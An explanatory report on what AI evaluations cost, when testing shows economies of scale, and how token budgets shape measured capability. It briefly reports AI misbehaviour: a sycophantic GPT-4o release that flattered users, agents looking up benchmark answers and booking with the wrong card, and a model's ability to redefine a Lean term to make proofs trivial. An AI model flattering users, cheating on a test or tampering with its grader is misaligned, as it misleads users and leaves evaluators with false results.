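# Economies of scale in AI testing and whether they concentrate capability in a few developers

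## What is AI testing, and what would economies of scale in it look like?

AI testing means running an artificial intelligence system on chosen inputs, or putting it in front of chosen users, and recording what happens. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, test them throughout development and again after release. Universities, government bodies and businesses that use the models also test them. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, are organisations that test models they did not build. Government testing bodies include the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025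 and then CAISI until autumn 2026.

Frontier developers have more money, computers and users than most other developers. One worry is that they can therefore test on a scale nobody else can reach, that each test costs them less as they run more, and that the resulting lead in knowledge and product quality leaves a few companies in control of the technology. This worry is plausible, but it combines several separate claims, some about costs and some about markets, and "testing" covers activities with quite different economics.

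### Three activities called testing

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after a ChatGPT update went wrong, describes one developer's whole testing routine. OpenAI's staff try out many small changes to the way they train a model, each on its own, and then combine them into a single updated version. These are development experiments, which are run to decide what to build. They use research compute, which is computation for experiments, data generation and training rather than for serving customers. Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) points out that the usual estimates of what a model costs to train count only the final training run, not the trial runs before it.

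Once a candidate model exists, OpenAI evaluates it. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how reliably it does it, or how it behaves. OpenAI's evaluations cover mathematics, coding and conversation, as well as how the model answers malicious users and people asking about suicide. OpenAI also tests its most advanced models for abilities that might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Customers become involved only afterwards, when OpenAI runs an A/B test, an experiment that shows randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and how they use the product.

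In April 2025 a new version of GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, went through all of this testing and was still sycophantic when released. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Each training change had looked beneficial by itself, the evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The company had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, so a large amount of testing missed the fault that mattered. Any claim that more testing brings more knowledge has to account for such cases.

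The three activities also depend on different resources. Anyone with access to a model and a budget can run evaluations on it. Development experiments require the ability to train the model. A/B tests require users. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists two related drawbacks of A/B tests: they take days or weeks to reach statistical significance, and they need enough traffic to reach it. A university with a big enough grant could copy many of a developer's evaluations, but the grant wouldn't give it ChatGPT's users for A/B tests.

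### The parts of an evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of reported problems from popular open-source Python projects. To pass a task, the model has to write a repair that fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. People use the words "benchmark" and "evaluation" differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government testing bodies. Its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), uses "evaluation" to mean a single set of tasks and acknowledges in a footnote that others would call that a benchmark.

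Older benchmarks mostly asked the model a question and graded its answer. In an agent evaluation, the model works through many steps with tools. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) asked an agent to build an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a simple breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in the forms and submit the app. The exercise cost about $1,000, nearly all of it for the agent to check, over ten days, whether Apple had finished its review. Costs tend to add up this way in agent evaluations because, as *EarlyEval* (2026) explains, every step requires at least one call to the model and a single task can take dozens of steps.

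A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a task. A poor scaffold can make a capable model score badly. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether an agent can reproduce published research results. A researcher then found faults in the grading and the task descriptions (for example, the grader rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…). The model scored 95% after those faults were fixed and it was given a less restrictive scaffold. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared repository of evaluation results, also finds that scaffold, model, running time and cost all change the conclusion one draws from an agent's score.

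Testers also have to decide how long to let the model work. They measure its work in tokens, which are units of text roughly the size of a short word or part of one, and developers price model use by the token. Test-time compute is the computation a model may use on a task during a test, and testers usually cap it with a token budget. If an evaluator gives an agent one million tokens to break into a practice computer network and the agent runs out halfway, the evaluator records a failure, even though the agent might have got in with a second million. The size of the budget matters more than it once did. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

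In red teaming, a tester plays the attacker and looks for ways to make the system misbehave. For example, if a model refuses to write malicious code, the tester might ask for the same code for a scene in a novel and see whether the model complies.

Testers have to repeat all of these tests because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next. An agent that completes a task 75% of the time will complete it three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). A tester who wants to know how reliably an agent does a task, and not just whether it can, has to pay for the extra attempts.

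### Average cost

A fixed cost is one that does not vary with the number of units a firm produces. In testing, it covers writing the tasks, checking that each one has a solution, and building the software that runs and grades them. The running cost is what the tester pays every time: tokens, machines, and staff who read through what the model did. If F is the fixed cost, c the cost of each run and q the number of runs, the average cost of a run is

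AC(q) = F/q + c

Take an invented test suite that costs $5 million to build and $50,000 to run.

| Runs | Share of building cost per run | Average cost per run | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $500,000 | $550,000 | $5.5 million |
| 100 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| 1,000 | $5,000 | $55,000 | $55 million |
| 10,000 | $500 | $50,500 | $505 million |

An organisation that runs the suite 1,000 times spends ten times as much as one that runs it ten times, so each run costs a tenth as much on average. This fall in average cost as quantity rises is an economy of scale. A developer can plausibly reach a high number of runs, since it can run the suite on every trial version of a model. An independent evaluator that tests a dozen finished models a year, once each, would pay about $467,000 a run in the first year.

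Most of the saving comes early. Going from 10 runs to 1,000 cuts the average cost per run by $495,000, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts it by another $4,500. The Open University defines the minimum efficient scale as the output beyond which average cost falls no further. Under the formula above, average cost never stops falling, so a workable definition is the smallest output at which it stops falling appreciably. If that means coming within 10% of the running cost, the threshold is F/(0.1 × c), which here is 1,000 runs. Organisations that grow beyond that gain little further cost advantage.

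The ratio of F to c therefore determines how much scale matters. Suppose the same suite consists of long agent tasks and costs $1 million to run. Ten runs now average $1.5 million each, 1,000 runs average $1.005 million, and the threshold drops to 50 runs. Testing is now far more expensive for everyone, but the small tester's disadvantage per run has shrunk from a factor of 10 to a factor of 1.5. The rising price of agent evaluations may well keep people from testing, but mainly because the total bill is large.

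However, test suites wear out. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to above 80% in a year, and a test that every leading model nearly passes is little help in judging which is better. Somebody then has to pay F again. This favours whoever tests most often, because they fit in more runs before the suite goes stale.

Size can also raise costs. CORE Econ's *Economies of scale and the cost advantages of large-scale production*, a chapter of a free economics textbook, gives the standard reason, which is that a bigger firm needs more layers of managers. Firms often respond by buying components from a specialist. A specialist that sold one test suite to many developers could reach 1,000 runs even if no single developer did.

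Economies of scope are savings from producing two different things together. Saylor Academy's *Economies of Scale and Scope* gives the example of Boeing, which spreads some of its research costs over both commercial and military jets. The equivalent in AI would be a developer writing a set of programming tasks as a test, then reusing them in altered form to train its next model. An organisation that only tests models could not make this saving. In manufacturing, economies of scope have been real but moderate. Koh and Raval (2025), in *Economies of Scope from Shared Inputs*, used 1970s data on large US manufacturers and estimated that halving the inputs a firm's product lines share would lower its revenue by 3.4% on average. Factories of that period are a loose guide to software, where copying a task costs nothing.

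### Being richer and having lower unit costs

Now suppose that the test suite is public, so nobody has to build it, and that each run costs everyone $50,000. A developer runs it 1,000 times for $50 million and a university runs it ten times for $500,000. The developer learns much more because it has more money to spend, but there are no economies of scale, since both pay the same per run.

Many complaints about the cost of testing are of this kind. *EarlyEval* discusses public benchmarks and describes how the dozens of runs in a development cycle make frequent evaluation too expensive for many practitioners. *Messier* (2026), a collection of agent test results, similarly describes a widening gap between well-resourced and under-resourced groups. Its evaluations cost about $10,000, and it releases the results so that others don't have to repeat them.

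A large buyer may also pay less per run because it can bargain for a discount. CORE Econ treats this separately from economies of scale in production. The distinction makes sense because the discount moves money from the supplier to the buyer without reducing the computation the test uses.

The distinction affects how to address the gap. A grant is the obvious remedy for a difference in wealth, but sharing works better when there is a true economy of scale. If a hundred groups split the cost of the $5 million suite and ran it ten times each, each group would pay $55,000 a run, the same as the developer with 1,000 runs to itself.

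### What might end up in few hands

Concentration could mean concentration of capability, where only a few organisations can build the most capable systems. It could also mean concentration of market power, which a firm has when it can act against its customers' interests without losing them to a rival. The textbook chapter *Competition policy and economics* (2025) lists the harms that competition law is meant to prevent, including worse products, suppressed innovation and less choice. Capability and market power need not go together. Korinek and Vipra found that the leading models were almost equally capable in late 2024, when OpenAI had far more users than its rivals.

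Knowledge of what models can do may also be concentrated, and money is only part of the reason. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish a capacity gap, meaning a lack of resources, from a control gap, in which people contribute to an evaluation without authority over its priorities, methods, publication or continuation. They open with a joint government exercise on AI agents in 2025. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no document records Kenya running a model. Adan and colleagues note that this does not establish whether Kenya could have repeated the tests alone. Still, a larger budget would not fix an evaluator's dependence on a developer for access to the model.

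### Five links

For testing at scale to concentrate AI in a few companies, five things have to be true.

1. Large developers test more than everyone else, with more runs, longer runs or more experiments.
2. Scale explains their advantage. The alternatives are that they are richer, or that they own the models and the user base.
3. Outsiders cannot match it by pooling their money, sharing results, hiring specialists or drawing on public funds.
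4. The additional testing improves the developers' products or strengthens their control of the market. The GPT-4o episode is a reminder that it can do neither.
5. The advantage lasts longer than it takes rivals to catch up.

The full thesis fails if any of these is false, though weaker versions can survive. If developers lead only because they are rich, they still lead, and cheaper or shared test suites will do little to close the gap. If the additional testing doesn't improve products or profits, customers have less to fear, but a government that wants to know whether a model is dangerous may still have to ask the company that made it.

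## How much does a thorough evaluation cost?

In 2022, researchers at Stanford released HELM, a collection of 42 test scenarios for language models. Running one commercial model through all of them cost between $85 and $10,926 in usage fees, and testing all 30 models cost roughly $100,000. These figures appear in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a cost survey from the EvalEval Coalition. The models are long obsolete, and the figures date from a time when most tests still consisted of questions with short answers.

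A single question of that kind is very cheap. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) estimated what Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs per item on 19 benchmarks of ordinary questions and four agent benchmarks. Sixteen of the 19 cost less than two cents a question, while the agent benchmarks cost from $0.38 to $1.89 a task. At those rates, the 4,253 questions of DebugBench, a programming test, cost about $21, and the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost about $595.

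### Agent tests

The fullest public accounts of agent testing come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. They paid about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, each a single agent's attempt at one task, for an average of $1.84 per run. A full pass through a benchmark averaged $13 for the cheapest, a test of scientific data analysis, and over $450 for the most expensive, Online Mind2Web, which tests web navigation. The team did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000.

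Averages are a poor guide to the price of a particular pass. On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and reasoning, Hugging Face lists passes that cost from $7.80 to $2,829. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) found that the cost per task on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified varied 400-fold, from $0.08 with one model to $32 with another. Token prices and token counts both vary widely. Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a scaffold that keeps sending the model long web pages can multiply the token count.

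More recent prices show the same spread. According to figures collected in *EarlyEval*, one pass by a frontier model in June 2026 cost $715 to $935 on SWE-bench Verified, $122 to $1,305 on GAIA and $641 to $2,270 on a version of SWE-bench that includes images. HAL has grown to 29,923 runs across 54 models, but *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are still missing from its data because agent evaluations are expensive.

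*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) was the most expensive recent evaluation. It tested nine models on 341 problems from advanced mathematics texts, which they had to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The 3,069 runs cost $125,606, or about $41 each, which is 22 times HAL's average. A successful run cost about $28 and a failed one about $57, so failed runs made up 61.8% of the total cost. More than half of the total was spent on 125 problems that at most one model could solve, which are the problems that show the limit of current ability.

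Agent tests can still be cheap. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) has 555 tasks in the kind of software sales teams use. Running Gemini 3.8 Flash on all of them cost $16.12, about three cents a task.

### Tests that train models

Some tests require the agent, or the tester, to train a model. The Well is a collection of 16 physics and biology datasets for judging new neural network designs. To test one design, a researcher trains it on every dataset with five different settings. Each of these 80 training runs takes 12 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a total of 960 chip-hours.

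In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. With OpenAI's o1 as the agent, model use cost about $400 a paper, or $8,000 in total. Grading against 8,316 criteria added $1,320, and chip time brought the total to about $9,500 for one agent. The grading figure assumes a cheap model as the judge. With o1 as the judge, grading would cost about $830 a paper, or $16,600, which is more than the $8,000 spent on the agent's model use. For groups that can't afford the full test, OpenAI also built a version that skips running the code. It costs about $4,200 but doesn't show whether the code works.

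Hugging Face gives these costs for one pass by one model or agent:

| Test | What happens | Cost of one pass | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | Questions | $85–$10,926 | Fees in 2022 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Agent repairs software | $4–$1,600 | HAL, April 2026 |
| GAIA | Agent searches and reasons | $7.80–$2,829 | HAL, April 2026 |
| RE-Bench | Agent does AI research tasks | $140–$840 | 2024 test, chip time only |
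| The Well | Tester trains a new design | about $2,400 | 2024 test, chip time only |
| MLE-Bench | Agent enters 75 data-science contests | about $5,500 | 2024 test, chips and model use |
| PaperBench | Agent reproduces 20 papers | about $9,500 | Chips, model use and grading |

The most expensive GAIA run costs more than The Well, so training tests are not always more expensive than agent tests. But a tester can make GAIA cheap by choosing a cheap model, while The Well's procedure requires 960 chip-hours.

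### Why repetition multiplies the bill

Nearly all of these sums buy a single pass, which gives a noisy score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the pass. They warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may be only noise.

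Averaging over several passes reduces the noise, but slowly. A standard formula for the number of passes that each of two agents needs is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the score from one pass and δ is the true difference between the agents. The constants allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points. With σ at 1.5, detecting a two-point difference takes about nine passes per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of passes needed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports the same figures from a power analysis on this benchmark. At $715 a pass, comparing two agents costs about $12,900 if they differ by two points and about $51,500 if they differ by one.

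HAL's $40,000 paid for one pass on each of 81 combinations of model and benchmark. Hugging Face calculates that eight passes on each would cost about $320,000, which is 8 × $40,000, because each pass costs as much as the first. In the average-cost formula, repetition therefore adds only to the running cost.

Repeated runs also show how reliable an agent is. On τ-bench, a customer service test, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on one attempt to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 60% chance of success, the second figure would be 1.7% (0.6⁸). The agent evidently handles some tasks dependably and others erratically, and a company considering deploying it would want to know which tasks it handles dependably.

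Some tests need far less repetition. Arnal and colleagues ran two models three times each on 72 of their problems, and each model got the same result all three times on 69 of them. One likely reason is that the agents could check a proof in Lean and correct it repeatedly before submitting. A tester can also use an inexpensive pilot to decide how many repeats to run. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes a pilot in which the model answers 100 questions ten times each. The tester then compares the variation among answers to the same question with the variation between questions. Once the first quantity, divided by the number of repeats, is much smaller than the second, further repeats add little.

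### Why question sets shrink and agent tests mostly don't

Fixed question sets can be run with far less computing. One study cut the computing needed for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. Another estimated models' full scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to within about 2% using 100 questions instead of 14,000.

The tester starts with a grid of right and wrong answers, with a row for each model already tested and a column for each question. Many columns look alike because the same models fail the same questions. The tester groups similar columns, keeps one question from each group and weights it by the size of the group. A new model answers only those questions, and the weighted total estimates its full score. Questions that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, can be dropped because they don't distinguish between models. Item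 response theory, the statistics behind many school exams, quantifies how informative each question is. If a model has probability p of answering correctly, the question's information about its ability is proportional to p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for an even chance and 0.0475 for a 95% chance, so the first question provides about five times as much information as the second.

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 papers on such methods and found no ratio that is safe for every benchmark. Separating two models of similar ability may take almost all the questions. Methods that rely on the grid also tend to lose their advantage over a random sample of questions when a new model is much better than the old ones.

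Agent benchmarks can't be cut as much as MMLU, which was reduced by a factor of 140. Ndzomga proposes running only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, roughly a two- to three-and-a-half-fold reduction by Hugging Face's estimate. The benchmarks in the study started with between 45 and 307 tasks, and cutting a 50-task benchmark by a factor of 140 would leave less than one task. Each remaining task still needs its full sequence of steps, and results gathered with one scaffold don't transfer perfectly to another.

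The shortened tests also preserve agents' rankings better than their scores. When Ndzomga tested the approach on scaffolds it had not encountered, the best selection methods still ordered 90% of pairs of agents correctly, but explained only 65% of the variation in scores. That is good enough for a leaderboard, but Ndzomga advises against the method where someone needs to know an agent's absolute ability. Safety testers usually do, because whether a model can break into a network matters more to them than whether it does so better than last year's model.

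Testers can also cut runs short. *EarlyEval* describes software that stops a run once its outcome looks predictable, which saves 13% to 26% of the steps. Song and colleagues didn't run the agent at all. They predicted scores on four agent benchmarks from about 100 ordinary questions, for less than 1% of the cost. The typical error was under four points, and the method ordered about 85% of pairs of models correctly. This is an exception to the limit of three and a half times, and it looks useful for deciding which models deserve a full test. But an error of nearly four points is much larger than the improvements developers usually look for, and a proxy can't show how an agent behaves. In HAL's logs, for example, Kapoor and colleagues found agents looking up the benchmark's answers online and using the wrong credit card to book flights.

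Most of these shortcuts depend on earlier results. Ndzomga estimates that five to ten agents must complete the full benchmark before the filter becomes reliable. That is a fixed cost, so the saving is an economy of scale. Unless the results are public, it goes to whoever has tested the most. For tests that involve training models, Hugging Face knows of no general way to cut the cost without narrowing what the test measures.

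### Task writers, experts and secure environments

Writing the tasks also costs money. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI research assistants, reports this cost separately from the cost of running the test. A model generated the 144 cases for $1,611, and a pass by one of the three specialised research systems cost between $30 and $307. Building the test therefore cost about as much as five passes by the most expensive of these systems, or 54 by the cheapest. The $1,611 excludes staff time and covers only the cases kept from 720 candidates.

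People have to write some tests. For *AutoformBench*, for example, experts with at least a PhD translated each theorem into Lean. A second expert checked each translation, as did Arnal and colleagues.

Human baselines take still more skilled labour. To say that an agent matches an expert, testers need experts to attempt the same tasks. METR's RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, includes 71 attempts by human experts, each lasting up to eight hours. That is up to 568 hours of work, which would cost nearly $57,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. The chip time for an agent to go through the tasks once would cost at most $840.

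Agents also need a safe place to work and a grader they can't tamper with. In *AutoformBench*, each agent works in a sealed environment with no internet access. A second sealed environment then copies out only the proof and checks it against a clean version of the problem, because a model skilled in Lean can redefine a term to make the theorem trivial. Kapoor and colleagues wrote their own software to run tests on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. Setting up one benchmark could previously take a person a week. The team also paid for one scaffold's results, then discarded them after finding that its instructions contained examples from the test.

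For smaller organisations this labour can be as much of an obstacle as the computing. Abbas and colleagues maintain inspect_evals, a free collection of more than 70 evaluations set up by AISI and two non-profit partners. Volunteers do much of the work, spending five weeks turning a published benchmark into working software. They are supposed to check the software by reproducing the original results on the full set of tasks. They often run only $100 worth, or 10% to 20% of the data, and so risk missing rare but important cases.

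Unlike repeats, these are mostly fixed costs, so they weigh less per run on an organisation that tests a great deal.

### Falling prices and rising bills

Falling AI prices have not solved the problem, because the best available model costs more to run each year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten a year, though the estimate for SWE-bench Verified rests on only 13 data points and is compatible with no fall at all. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of three to 18 a year.

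Both trends can hold because better scores take more computing. If the price of a token falls tenfold but the next improvement needs 100 times as many tokens, the bill goes up tenfold. Suppose a pass costs $1,000 this year. At the slower of each pair of rates, a tester could get the same score next year for $200, but a pass with the new best model would cost $3,000. Across all models, good and bad, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark had stayed flat or risen. Falling prices help people who study last year's abilities, but not those who have to test the newest model.

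Spending more on an evaluation often does not produce a higher score. On Online Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues paid $1,577 to test a combination of model and scaffold that scored 40%, and $171 to test another that scored 42%. The most expensive model gave the best accuracy for its price on only one of the nine benchmarks. Telling models to reason for longer did not improve their scores in 21 of 36 comparisons. The pattern persists in late 2026. On *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Claude Opus 5 scored 82.7% for $191, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83.6% for $16.12.

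This helps customers, who can buy the cheaper model, more than evaluators, who have to test whichever model has just come out at whatever price its maker charges. Evaluators can still choose the scaffold and the amount of reasoning, but they won't know which choice brings out the model's best performance without paying to try several. On some hard tasks, a bigger token budget reveals more ability. In *AutoformBench*, for example, models solved more problems as the spending limit rose.

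### A university's budget and a developer's

A university group with $50,000 a year to spend on evaluations could reproduce HAL once, with no repeat runs, put five agents through PaperBench, or settle three comparisons on SWE-bench Verified between agents that differ by two points. It could not pay for *AutoformBench*. This budget is generous by academic standards. It is about five times what the evaluations in *Messier* cost, and according to Hugging Face, a single GAIA pass can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget. HAL drew on grants from two large philanthropic funders and on free credits from OpenAI, whose models it was testing.

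Hugging Face assumes that a frontier developer spends $50 million to $100 million training each model, not counting trial runs. HAL's $40,000 is less than 0.1% of that, and the version with eight repeats is between 0.3% and 0.6%, so such a developer can easily afford to test a finished model thoroughly.

Testing a model repeatedly during training costs much more. A developer that ran the $320,000 version every week for a year would spend $16.6 million, a sixth to a third of the assumed training cost. For small models, evaluation can cost more than training. The research group EleutherAI published 2,464 intermediate versions of its Pythia models, and evaluating them all could have exceeded the cost of training them. Developers also have to limit their testing, but only at a scale that most outsiders never reach.

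## What does a larger testing budget reveal?

The token budget of an agent evaluation affects its result as well as its cost. In 2026 AISI estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could reliably do security tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate was about 14 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* concludes from results like these that a model's capability is a curve of score against token budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score there is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

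### How testers measure the curve

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the method in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same tasks from five benchmarks, with caps of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. They also reused AISI's results from two sets of security tests, with caps of 50 million and 100 million. On the five benchmarks, each model could submit an answer, revise it and submit again, up to 999 times. It made five attempts at every task with feedback from the software on how it had done after each submission, and five without. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the model summarised its earlier steps and continued from the summary.

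A tester doesn't need a separate run for each budget. The software notes the token count κ at which an attempt first reaches its final score s. That attempt's score at a budget of t tokens is then

S(t) = s if κ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the curve is the average of S(t) over all attempts. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task, of which three succeed, after 400,000, 3 million and 9 million tokens. Its score is 20% with a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% with 5 million and 60% with 10 million.

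This scoring is generous because an attempt earns credit if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. In the condition without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks when McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission. The curves therefore show what a model can achieve, which is often more than a user would get.

In the security results, success rises slowly as the budget grows. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the budget raised success by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points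 over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern held, gaining another 5.4 points would require doubling the budget again, to 100 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which tested seven models on two simulated networks, found the same pattern and no plateau.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

A tester with 10 million tokens for a task can use them on one attempt or on ten attempts of a million each. A long attempt gives the model time to find and fix its mistakes, while several short ones let it start over.

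Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* why many short attempts at a task aren't interchangeable with one long attempt. The number of tokens a model needs to solve a particular task varies within a fairly narrow range. If a task takes 6 million to 9 million tokens, ten attempts of 1 million tokens each will all fail, but one attempt of 10 million has enough tokens to solve it.

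McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches at each benchmark's full budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, ten short attempts solved 61% of questions and one long attempt solved 42%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, ten short attempts solved 65% and one long attempt solved 63%, but three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts. A task counts as solved by short attempts if any of the ten answers is right, so achieving these rates in practice requires somebody who can recognise the right one.

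### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also compared tasks by length. For 78 of its own security tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, it plotted the fewest tokens any agent had needed against the time a skilled person would take. The points scatter widely around a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. AISI does not state which way round the exponent applies, but its examples (thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour, billions for a week) fit only if

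human time = k × tokens^a, with a between 0.7 and 1.0

The tokens a task needs therefore grow as human time to the power 1/a. If a one-hour task takes 2 million tokens, an eight-hour task takes 16 million when a is 1 and about 39 million when a is 0.7, because 8^(1/0.7) is about 19.5. A cap of 10 million would be too low for the eight-hour task in both cases.

The formula also gives a rough check on AISI's headline result. Raising the budget 20-fold should lengthen the tasks within reach by a factor of 20^a, which is between 8 and 20. AISI found that the 80% time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human) that a model completes four times out of five, rose from two hours to 14. That is a factor of seven, just below that range.

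A larger budget also makes progress look faster. Among models released over the previous year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, at the smaller budget, that horizons doubled every 4.7 months, or grew about sixfold a year. If the trend were 60% steeper, they would double every 2.9 months, or grow about 17-fold a year. This is only an illustration, because AISI fitted the two trends to different periods, but a government planning around the slower rate could badly underestimate horizons within a year.

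The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because it exceeds the longest task AISI tested, which takes a person 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks even with 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget could reveal little more. Testers in that position need harder tasks as well as more tokens. The progress represented by a sevenfold rise in task length also depends on the starting length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

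Researchers also disagree about what the relationship means. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that an agent which uses more tokens on a bigger job is doing more work, as a person would, and that this differs from paying for a better result on the same job. The agent's cost stays a constant share of the human cost if a is 1, but grows faster than the human cost if a is 0.7. The philosopher Toby Ord worries about the second case, because part of the apparent progress would then come from higher spending. Either way, a tester who sets a fixed cap will cut off the longest tasks first.

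The relationship may not hold in mathematics. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared models' token use with the fastest human solvers' times on a set of online problems. For most models, token use rose less than proportionally with human time, although the comparison excluded problems that a model failed more than half the time.

### Where more tokens buy little

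McFadyen and colleagues measured how much each benchmark's score rose when they exceeded testers' usual budget. Where published budgets vary, the table uses the largest.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
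| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result is based on 12 problems and varied greatly between models. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets are already generous. A tester who stopped at 1 million tokens would miss much more, since AISI found that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%.

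On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within the usual budget, even though it is tiny. AISI attributes this to a lack of feedback. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and a model giving medical advice can't do that. This explanation may be incomplete. Ten fresh attempts raised the share of HealthBench tasks on which a model passed a set threshold from 50% to 78%, so the models could produce better answers but didn't find them by working longer.

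A small coding experiment in *Interaction Scaling* (2026) supports the point about checking. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 15 hard tasks. With 1,000 tokens, it solved 80% through independent tries and 58% through a loop of testing and revising. With 5,000 tokens, it solved 78% through independent tries and 93% through the loop.

But an agent that can check its work may still lack the idea it needs. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents whose job was to improve another model. On the study's hardest benchmark, a mathematics contest, about 14 million additional tokens produced one more correct answer. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of finding weaknesses in encryption methods, the model Mythos 5 solved 42 of the 49 first-tier tasks with two hours for each and 47 with 16 hours. The extra time helped it carry out attacks but gave it no new cryptanalytic ability. On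 open research problems, *Into the Unknown* (2026) found no sign that longer runs produced better papers, though it observed how long agents chose to work rather than varying their budgets.

A larger budget can also show that an apparent difference in ability is a difference in speed. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) extended the time limits on Terminal-Bench by up to 32 times. At the standard limit, OpenAI's models had scored far higher with the Codex scaffold than with the Terminus-2 scaffold, but most of the gap disappeared with more time.

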